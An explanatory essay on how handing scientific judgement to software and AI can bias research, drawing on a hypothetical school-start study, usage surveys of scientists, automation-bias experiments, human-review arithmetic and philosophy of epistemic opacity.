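# Epistemic bias from delegating scientific judgement to computational systems

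## Scientific judgement and how it is handed to machines

Researchers have to decide what to measure, which readings to discard and what the results show. *Scientific judgement* means making choices like these, which data and rules leave open. Researchers now pass many of these choices to software and artificial intelligence (AI). *Delegation* means letting a computational system make the choice, or accepting its answer without independently assessing it.

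Delegating scientific judgement to machines can save months of work, but it can also produce *epistemic bias*, a systematic skew in what scientists find, believe or investigate. Human judgement is also biased, so the two should be compared with each other. Two kinds of remedy address the bias that machines introduce. *Interpretability* covers methods for finding out what a model's output depends on and how the model computes it. *Accountability* covers arrangements under which an identifiable person can explain, defend and correct a claim, and others can check it.

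### One study, choice by choice

A hypothetical study illustrates where judgement enters research. In a region with forty secondary schools, twenty have moved the first lesson from eight o'clock to nine, and a research team wants to know whether the change has helped the pupils.

"Any good" is too vague to test. The team could look at grades, sleep, road accidents or mood, and it picks mood, partly because mood matters and partly because the team can afford to measure it. It then has to choose a measure. A questionnaire scored from 0 to 60 is cheap. Clinic visits are firmer evidence, but they miss unhappy pupils whose families never see a doctor. Diaries give more detail than either, but someone has to judge whether "couldn't be bothered with anything today" describes low mood or an ordinary day.

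By the end of the year, one pupil in six has stopped answering. The team can drop these pupils or estimate their missing scores. The right choice depends on why the pupils stopped, which the team cannot tell from the missing answers. The team must also decide whether to adjust for family income, and whether to compare the schools' final scores or their change since the year before. Statisticians call defensible decisions like these, made on the way from raw data to a result, *analytic choices* or researcher degrees of freedom.

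If mood problems score 1.5 points lower at the late-starting schools, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.9, the team has a finding under the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance but not under a 1% threshold. The team can't calculate from the questionnaires which threshold to use. The choice depends on how bad it would be to rearrange bus timetables and parents' working days for nothing, and how bad it would be to leave pupils miserable when a later start would have helped. Philosophers of science call the risk of such mistakes *inductive risk*. The team must also judge whether the twenty schools, which volunteered, were better run to begin with, and whether a difference of 1.5 points out of 60 justifies the upheaval. Finally, an editor and some reviewers judge whether the paper should be published.

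Judgement affects the result most when effects are small and data are patchy, but it does not make the result arbitrary. If the late starters had scored fifteen points lower, almost any reasonable set of choices would have shown it.

### Random error, distortion and narrowing

Suppose the later start really lowers the score by 2 points. Teams that repeat the study in other regions will get results such as 1.4, 2.7 or 1.9, because they happen to sample different schools and pupils. This scatter is random error, and it shrinks as studies grow. Using four times as many schools cuts it roughly in half.

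Now suppose that the pupils who stop answering are mostly the unhappiest ones, and that more of them stop at the schools that kept the early start. A team that drops them makes the early schools look happier than they are. Its estimates then scatter around, say, 1.2 instead of 2. Statisticians put the two kinds of error in one formula:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

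Here the bias is −0.8, so its square is 0.64. If the standard error with 40 schools is 0.7, the variance is 0.49 and the total is 1.13. With 160 schools, the variance falls to about 0.12 and the total to 0.76. Adding more schools to this design makes the team more confident in the wrong figure and can't bring the total below 0.64.

This is *distortion*, epistemic bias in the answer to a question under study. *Narrowing* is epistemic bias in which questions, methods or viewpoints scientists pursue, and it can occur even when every answer is correct. Imagine that thirty teams ask the same AI model what to investigate about school hours, and it keeps suggesting mood and grades because most published work is about them. All thirty might do sound research, but nobody would study the pupils who lose an hour of paid work in the afternoon, or the younger brothers and sisters who now walk home alone.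 The formula above cannot measure this loss, because there is no estimate to be wrong.

Both problems can arise without machines. A team that believes in later starts can convince itself that whichever exclusions favour them are justified, and academic fashion narrowed fields long before researchers could ask chatbots for topics.

### Four roles for AI

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, sort the uses that scientists propose for AI into four roles. The roles run from the start of a research project to its end, and each fits a stage of the school study.

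The *Oracle* searches and summarises the literature, and may generate hypotheses from it. It is appealing because scientists publish far more than anyone can read. The school team would use an Oracle first, to learn what earlier work on school hours found and what remains open. If the team accepts the answer without checking it, the system's output will determine their research question.

A *Surrogate* supplies data that are slow, costly or impractical to collect. Social scientists have proposed simulated participants in place of people, and scientists in other fields have proposed generated medical images, nucleic-acid sequences and cosmological structures. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and produces text, code and judgements on request. In the school study, an LLM could write the answers that the sixth of the pupils who stopped answering would supposedly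 have given. That would hand the LLM the team's hardest question about the data: why those pupils stopped.

The *Quant* prepares and analyses datasets too large or complex for people to handle. Biologists already use AI to annotate cell types and protein functions. For the school team, a Quant would label thousands of diary entries for low mood, then pick the covariates and fit the model. The *Arbiter*, which comes last, screens manuscripts, drafts reviews or predicts whether a finding will replicate. It would help an editor decide whether to publish the school team's paper.

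Messeri and Crockett capitalise the names to signal that these visions are not inevitable, and they do not present the list as exhaustive. It omits drafting the paper, when a team decides how strongly to word its conclusion. They also point out that the roles increase the need for one another. Surrogates produce datasets so large that only Quants can analyse them, and the extra papers make more work for Arbiters and Oracles. Scientists hope to gain both productivity and objectivity. Messeri and Crockett worry that trust in such tools breeds illusions of understanding, in which people believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They state explicitly that they are not arguing for keeping AI out of science.

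A team can use a computational system in a role without delegating the judgement that goes with it. If the team asks an Oracle for fifty papers and then reads them, it has delegated the search but still decides what the papers show.

### Delegation before AI

Scientists have handed choices to computers for decades, often without noticing. The standard regression commands in common statistics packages drop every case with a missing value unless the user specifies otherwise. A school team in the 1990s that ran such a command excluded pupils with missing answers, whether or not anyone on the team had thought about them. Similarly, the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended the 5% significance threshold in the 1920s as a convenient cut-off, and programs later printed asterisks beside the results that passed it.

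Scientists who use simulations delegate judgement in a different way. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are usually tens of kilometres wide or more, far too large to represent individual clouds, so modellers write approximate formulas for clouds and tune the constants in them. A hydrologist who uses the output of such a model in a flood forecast relies on those constants, usually without having her own view on how to model clouds.

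LLMs mostly widen the range of judgements that researchers can delegate. A software default is one fixed rule for one step, and a careful user can look it up in the manual. An LLM can supply an answer at any stage of the school study, from the research question to the referee's report, and rewording the request may change the answer.

### How much scientists delegate now

Not everyone accepts that the core of judgement can move to a machine. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), an economic analysis of how research produces knowledge, treats human judgement as indispensable for trade-offs, nuances of context and abductive inference (reasoning from a puzzling observation to the explanation that would best account for it). This is a modelling assumption. The best evidence so far of what scientists do in practice comes from two large studies from the autumn of 2026, both by companies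 that sell the tools in question.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT through an OpenAI plan for researchers. The scientists came from seven fields, from biology to physics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

The choice of question is where the study bears most directly on judgement. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the findings, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting only those who sent at least three such messages. The messages about ideas divided as follows:

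| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea | about 36% |
| Supplied a specific question to work on | about 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose a research question | about 23% |
| Unclassified | about 6% |

So in roughly seven messages out of ten, the scientist already had a question or idea. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate while they are still exploring directions, but typically bring their own question once they are developing a specific idea. The school team, for example, might first ask ChatGPT whether to study mood or grades, and later ask it to sharpen the wording of a question about mood. The early requests matter for narrowing because they come before the team has ruled anything out. Liao himself raised the open question of how many of the proposed ideas survive (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*,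 China Science Daily).

Liao and colleagues also measured how often scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision of what ChatGPT had produced. They did so after about one-third of requests on average, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The other two-thirds are not necessarily delegation, because usage logs do not record whether the scientist believed the answer. A scientist may test code on a case with a known result, open the paper behind a summary, or ignore the reply altogether, and none of this appears in the chat. The count can also overstate how much scientists check, since asking ChatGPT to check its own answer is not an independent assessment.

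These figures have other limitations. An automatic classifier sorted the messages. OpenAI's team did not read them, to protect the scientists' privacy, so no one could check the sorting. 许 notes that the study had not been peer reviewed and that everyone in it had signed up because they were interested in AI.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a broader study from Google, combined about 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. To isolate scientific use in the Gemini logs, the researchers filtered out private and educational use, kept the occupations in which research is concentrated, and then used a classifier to pick out scientific work. They found that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised ones for predictions, data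 generation and classification within a field. In Messeri and Crockett's terms, much of the Surrogate's and the Quant's work therefore happens in tools that chat logs don't cover.

The scientists in Google's survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported substantial time spent verifying AI output, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions. According to 许, about 45% of the 251 scientists OpenAI surveyed said that having to check or correct answers limited the tool's value. People who report this much checking are not accepting every answer they get. These are all self-reports, however, and 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts that people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity well.

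OpenAI and Google have a clear commercial interest in these findings. OpenAI's *Science* news page lists the usage study beside an announcement, also dated 16 November 2026, that the company was expanding the plan it had studied to 200,000 researchers. Most of Codreanu's co-authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. This is a reason to look for figures from elsewhere, though not to discard these, and the findings about checking and safer questions hardly read as advertising. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* summarises a survey of 6,215 researchers that was broadly representative of two organisations. It found that 25.9% used AI at least daily and 22.2% never used it for work, whereas nearly half of Google's respondents reported daily use. The surveys' dates and populations also differ, so who ran them cannot explain the whole gap. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and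 Competition (2025) found that researchers who use AI tools tend to think better of the tools' effect on research quality. OpenAI's respondents were all users, and 98% of them expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

Counts of messages will become a poorer guide to how much judgement scientists delegate as they turn to AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, within the company, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with people still central to the work. If the school team gives an agent its data file and asks whether the later start helped, the log will contain one request, even though the agent may have picked the exclusions, the covariates and the model before the team sees any results.

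## Why researchers defer to a tool, and when they should

The school team may not be careless to accept whatever an agent makes of its data file, since scientists accept most of what they know without checking it. Nobody has time to redo the work behind every instrument, dataset and citation. The philosopher Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this kind of trust is rational, and that people who refuse it end up with worse beliefs.

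In Hardwig's argument, an expert, A, has evidence for a claim, such as that a certain drug does not cure cancer. B could not do the research and may not be able to follow A's evidence, but has good reasons to think that A did the research properly. Hardwig holds that these reasons make B's belief in the claim rational, although they are about A and are not evidence about the drug. If B read up on the subject and made up his own mind, he would replace a tested opinion with a cruder one. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

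Experts rely on other people's evidence for much of their own field. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Physicists spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then split into five groups to search more than two million pictures for the 47 events they needed. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

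Hardwig also sets limits on deference. A chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence. B may refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues, and may have to suspend judgement if the experts disagree. Hardwig was writing about people, but a tool can meet part of his condition if someone has tested it on many similar cases, because its record is then a reason to trust it. When an LLM picks the school team's covariates, the team usually has no such record, and the chain may not end with anyone who has evidence for the choice.

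### Formulas against experts

The best evidence that people should sometimes defer to a mechanical procedure comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning the same information about a person into a forecast, such as whether a patient will relapse. The clinical method relies on an expert's judgement, while the statistical method uses a formula to combine the information.

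Decades later, Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 such comparisons and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the same advantage as consistent but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and cites another review, limited to mental-health practitioners, in which statistical models also did better.

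Some of this evidence is old and weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the reviews of one much-studied case, judgements of how dangerous someone is. They found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments ...?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools still predicted offending significantly better, and allowing for the quality of the studies did not change this.

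Meehl's finding has held up, but it applies to a narrow kind of delegation. The formulas combined facts that people had already chosen to collect, and researchers could find out later who had relapsed or reoffended. Several scholars therefore propose that people should pick the predictors and models should combine them. In the school study, labelling diary entries for low mood comes close to what Meehl studied, because the team can label a few hundred entries by hand and count the disagreements. The team can't check its choice of mood over grades in this way, because no later event will show that the choice was correct.

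### Automation bias

People also defer to a tool despite evidence in front of them that it is wrong, or overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. Both are forms of *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard names for these mistakes, calling the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A member of the school team commits the first kind if she reads a plainly miserable diary entry and leaves the program's label, "ordinary day", in place. She commits the second if half of one school's diaries never loaded and she doesn't notice because no warning appeared. People also make the opposite mistake when, after too many false alarms, they stop using a tool that would have helped them.

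People defer to a tool partly because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also if they viewed AI more favourably. Researchers now delegate similar tasks every day. Inexperience, workload and time pressure are less certain causes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, finds earlier research inconclusive on whether they reliably make it worse.

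Another common explanation is that machine output looks objective, because a score or a fluent paragraph has no visible author whose career interests might bias it. Lin and Sohail (2026), in *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI*, add that an LLM's answer looks like a finished expert argument, whereas readers have to piece search results together themselves. They cite evidence that users overestimate LLMs' accuracy and that longer explanations persuade them more, regardless of substance.

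Some experiments don't fit this explanation well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the medical advice themselves but told participants that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred academic texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. People may therefore defer to a tool mostly because it gives them a ready answer, and only slightly because it is a machine.

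### Taking an answer for understanding

People who can get an answer easily may come to believe they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the underlying error the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after attempting the explanation. Messeri and Crockett list this illusion among those they expect AI tools to encourage in scientists.

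Suppose the agent tells the school team that the later start lowered the mood score by 1.5 points, and adds a paragraph about teenage sleep. Anyone on the team can repeat the paragraph at a conference, but they may have trouble answering a listener who asks why the agent compared changes in score. Comparing final scores, adjusted for each school's initial score, might have given a different answer. Statisticians call this conflict Lord's paradox. It arises when the groups have different initial scores, which may well be the case for schools that volunteered for a later start.

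Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, uses Lord's paradox to explain why LLMs differ from pocket calculators. People who rely on calculators may get worse at mental arithmetic, but the rules of arithmetic are exact and anyone can look them up. An LLM asked to resolve the paradox may give a different answer each time, all of them plausible and some supported by references that don't exist. Cruz also makes the far more contentious claim that LLMs cannot think at all, but her comparison with calculators does not depend on it.

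The direct evidence is still thin. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people who had fluent help from an LLM reported high understanding and learned the least. Cruz cites several experiments that found less engagement and learning, but calls the literature new and preliminary. Much of it concerns students, who are learning something for the first time. A researcher who has run fifty regressions may see at once what an agent's summary leaves out. Lin and Sohail worry about researchers who lack that experience and predict "pseudo-competence", the ability to generate plausible study designs with an AI without being able to recognise a fundamental flaw in one.

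### Experts who receive wrong advice

Expertise helps people resist bad advice, but experts still sometimes follow it. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. The researchers deliberately made twelve of the other forty wrong.

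| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the product was fictional, and the researchers chose its 30% error rate in the later cases. The table doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include unaided accuracy. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that level, while correct advice improved it greatly.

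Recent results with LLMs are more mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM helped physicians with less experience but made no difference to specialists. When the model's output was biased, most of the benefit disappeared.

Experts did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical LLM. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, statements with no basis in the patient's records, in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. One likely reason is that the mistakes were easy to check. For example, AMIE mentioned a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly state, which a cardiologist can check by reading the report.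 A radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS rating can check it only against her own reading of the image.

None of these experiments tested scientists working on their own data. Researchers usually have more time than a radiologist, and they can rerun an analysis differently. But they may not learn for years, if ever, that they were wrong, and they often want a particular result. A school team that believes in later starts has a strong reason to hope that the agent's analysis is right, whereas a physician has little reason to hope that the software's diagnosis is.

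### When a human check makes things worse

Organisations often respond to these risks by having a person review each output before anyone uses it. Whether this improves accuracy depends on two numbers that organisations rarely measure.

Take a tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its correct answers. She therefore repairs $100c$ cases and spoils $900f$:

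$$\text{correct after review} = 900 + 100c - 900f$$

Review helps only if $100c$ is larger than $900f$, so $c$ has to be more than nine times $f$. The tool gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so wrongly changing a small share of the right answers can cancel the benefit of correcting a much larger share of the wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
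|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything ($c=0$, $f=0$) | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Catches most errors but is too suspicious ($c=60\%$, $f=10\%$) | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| Breaks even ($c=45\%$, $f=5\%$) | 45 | 45 | 90.0% |
| Intervenes selectively ($c=40\%$, $f=2\%$) | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |

The suspicious reviewer catches 50% more errors than the selective one, but she makes the results worse overall. Automation bias pushes a reviewer toward the top row, where her review makes the results look checked without improving them.

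The radiologists' figures show how demanding the condition is. The very experienced ones rated 45.5% of scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and departed from a correct suggestion 17.7% of the time, so their $c$ was only about 2.6 times their $f$. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, their final accuracy would be about 79%. For the inexperienced radiologists, it would be about 74%. These estimates are rough because people might treat a better tool differently, and some of the departures may have been to a neighbouring category on the scale.

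For a tool that is right in a share $p$ of cases, the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reviewer needs a ratio of only 1.5 if the tool is right 60% of the time, but 99 if it is right 99% of the time. Reviewing therefore gets harder as tools improve, at least when every mistake counts the same. If leaving an error in place did five times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, the threshold for the 90% tool would fall from $9f$ to $1.8f$. Setting the threshold again involves inductive risk, because someone has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

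*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems.

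In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they overrode more of its right answers than its wrong ones. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI got 27 birds in 100 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly involve choosing between fixed options, and vary enormously in their results, so the averages poorly predict how any particular research team would do.

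In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM outperformed both the LLM alone and students without it. But a good tool helps little if people reject its correct answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well by itself on written cases, yet physicians with access to it did not reason significantly better than colleagues using conventional resources.

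*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments like those in Vaccaro's review give people too little opportunity to learn when the AI is reliable. *Trusting the Tool* cites some evidence that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Adding explanations is less dependable, and made no significant difference in Vaccaro's data. To estimate its own $c$ and $f$, the school team could take diary entries whose correct labels it knows, deliberately mislabel some, and mix them all in with the entries its reviewers check.

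### Whether reliance erodes the skill to check

The share of errors that a reviewer catches can also fall over time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that this can happen to pathologists who examine bone marrow. Hospitals want AI for this work because specialists are scarce. But as the software takes over routine samples, pathologists get less practice and may lose the skill they need to notice its errors. Lin and Sohail describe a similar cycle in research, where people check an AI's answers less often because the answers keep proving satisfactory and checking seems less worth the effort.

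The most direct measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

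The evidence on LLMs and reasoning is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes warnings about trainees who accept fluent answers too early, but these come from viewpoints and surveys. Trials that measure how well people perform with an LLM cannot settle the matter either, because the question is what people can do once they no longer have it. Lin and Sohail's article is a perspective without new data, and it also describes ways AI could build skill, such as giving immediate feedback on a draft that a supervisor might take weeks to read.

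They expect the risk to depend on the task. A researcher who forgets how to format citations loses little, because the rules are fixed and anyone can check the result. They rate the risk as very high for generating hypotheses, designing methods and finding flaws in a design. Trainees are the most exposed, because experienced researchers learned these skills before they could delegate them. A doctoral student whose agent has always decided which data to exclude may never have had to defend such a decision.

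## Whether an opaque system can justify a scientific claim

A researcher defending a decision about which data to exclude has to give reasons that other people can examine. If a computational system made the decision, even the people who built the system may be unable to give those reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can still be justified in believing such a system's output, and the answer affects what a team should check before relying on it.

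### What opacity is

A process has *epistemic opacity* for a person if she doesn't know every element of it that matters for justifying its result. Humphreys (2009) gave this definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, and called a process *essentially* opaque to someone who, by her nature, could never know all of those elements. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two ways a person can lack this knowledge. The steps may be lost before anyone can inspect them, or they may all be recorded but be too numerous to check. Opacity also depends on what the person knows. For example, a program that prints a greeting is not opaque to an engineer who knows her computer's circuits.

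Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates opacity by what the user fails to know:

| What is opaque | What the user would need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | The rules that turn input into output | Nobody can state the rule by which a neural network sorts images |
| The code | How the program carries out those rules | Two standard cosmology packages disagreed because of coding errors that their users had not noticed |
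| The run | What happened on one occasion, with one machine and one set of data | Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope |

A user can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Anyone with a copy of a small neural network can trace every number through it and still not know why it classified a particular mole as cancerous. A programmer may know exactly which formula she wants but not know that a library function processes her data differently.

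The distinction helps the school team. If its agent writes a 200-line analysis script, the team can read and rerun it, even though nobody can say why the LLM picked those covariates. The team can defend the covariates with its own reasons, so the LLM's opacity no longer matters. But if the LLM labels the diary entries directly, the data come from an opaque step, with no script for the team to read.

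### Whether someone must be able to check the steps

Durán and Formanek reconstruct the sceptical case against opaque systems roughly as follows:

1. A scientist is justified in believing a result only if she can access and check the steps that led to it.
2. No human can do this for most scientific computing.
3. Therefore, scientists are not justified in believing most computed results.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, which would rule out weather forecasts as well as LLMs. Creel's demand is more moderate. She grants that a system's record of success matters, but argues that scientists still need as much transparency as they can get, both to explain phenomena and to catch artifacts, which are results that come from the program and not from the world. Often the only way to verify a computation is with another computation, so inspecting the program may be the best check available. But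 her cosmology example also supports the other side, because scientists discovered those errors by comparing the two packages' results, which doesn't require reading the code.

Durán and Formanek agree that humans can't check the steps, but deny that justification requires checking them. Under their view, *computational reliabilism*, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives true results most of the time. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine is a reason to expect another, even for a drinker who doesn't know how the machine works, but a faulty machine makes a good cup only by luck.

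In the simplest form of reliabilism, it is enough that the process is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone has reason to think so. Durán and Formanek consider this too lax for science and ask researchers for evidence of reliability. They list four sources:

- Verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether quite different models give the same result.
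- The history of similar methods, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends. Hardwig required a chain of trust to end with someone who holds the evidence, but with an opaque system there may be no such person.

Google researchers have since applied the same idea to AI agents. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

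A good score alone, however, is not enough to justify a scientific claim. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos. Roughly 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the authorities. Given one photo from each group, the network ranked the pair correctly about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because who counts as one depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing connected these to the shape of a face.

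Durán therefore counts a system's fit with established science as one of the signs that it is reliable, alongside its technical performance and scrutiny by other researchers. This lets reliabilists reject the face classifier, but they then need evidence about the subject matter as well as a record of correct outputs.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, defines *link uncertainty* as a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. She argues that this lack of evidence, not the model's complexity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model.

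Her first example is a transparent model, the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation with two kinds of coin on a chequerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, yet the model shows only how mild preferences *could* divide a city. Researchers didn't test it against real populations until years later, and then found limited evidence that such preferences play a part.

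Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. A melanoma classifier works from photos of skin, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records, but much less is known about why its predictors matter. The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photos on dating sites. Given five photos of each person, it correctly identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

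The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Researchers also need some idea of what the network responds to in order to establish the link. Sullivan relies on knowing that one network used grooming, and she accepts that a model must not be a black box at the highest level. Her paper *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* goes further and argues that greater inductive risk calls for more transparency as well as stricter external validation.

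### When the system only supplies the idea

Scientists can avoid much of this dispute by using an opaque system's output as a suggestion. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they defend it. He argues that opacity is a problem mainly in justification.

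His example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number that captures some of its algebraic properties. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. They then worked out which measurements most affected the prediction, narrowed these down to three and formulated a conjecture. The first version was false, but they proved a corrected one. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be valid however they had arrived at the conjecture.

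Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes the same distinction for drug discovery and code suggestion, where an independent check justifies the result and the AI only speeds up the search. He notes an exception when it matters how many good candidates the search missed, since checking the ones it found can't reveal this. A later check also doesn't correct narrowing, because it covers only the hypotheses the system suggested.

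### A predicted protein

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Laboratories otherwise use X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or cryo-electron microscopy, which *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes as labour-intensive. Suppose a laboratory gets a prediction, crystallises the protein and finds the same shape. All four positions then support believing the result. A critic who wants to examine the grounds can check the diffraction data. Reliabilists can add a success to AlphaFold's record. The experiment has removed Sullivan's link uncertainty about this protein's shape. For Duede, the prediction was a hypothesis that the laboratory then justified.

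Scorzato lists protein folding among the uses in which an independent check justifies the claim. Duede cites it as a case where the network's output is itself the finding, so opacity makes the claim harder to justify. Scorzato's description is accurate for proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined, and Duede's is accurate for the rest. AlphaFold's developers have published far more predicted shapes than laboratories have determined.

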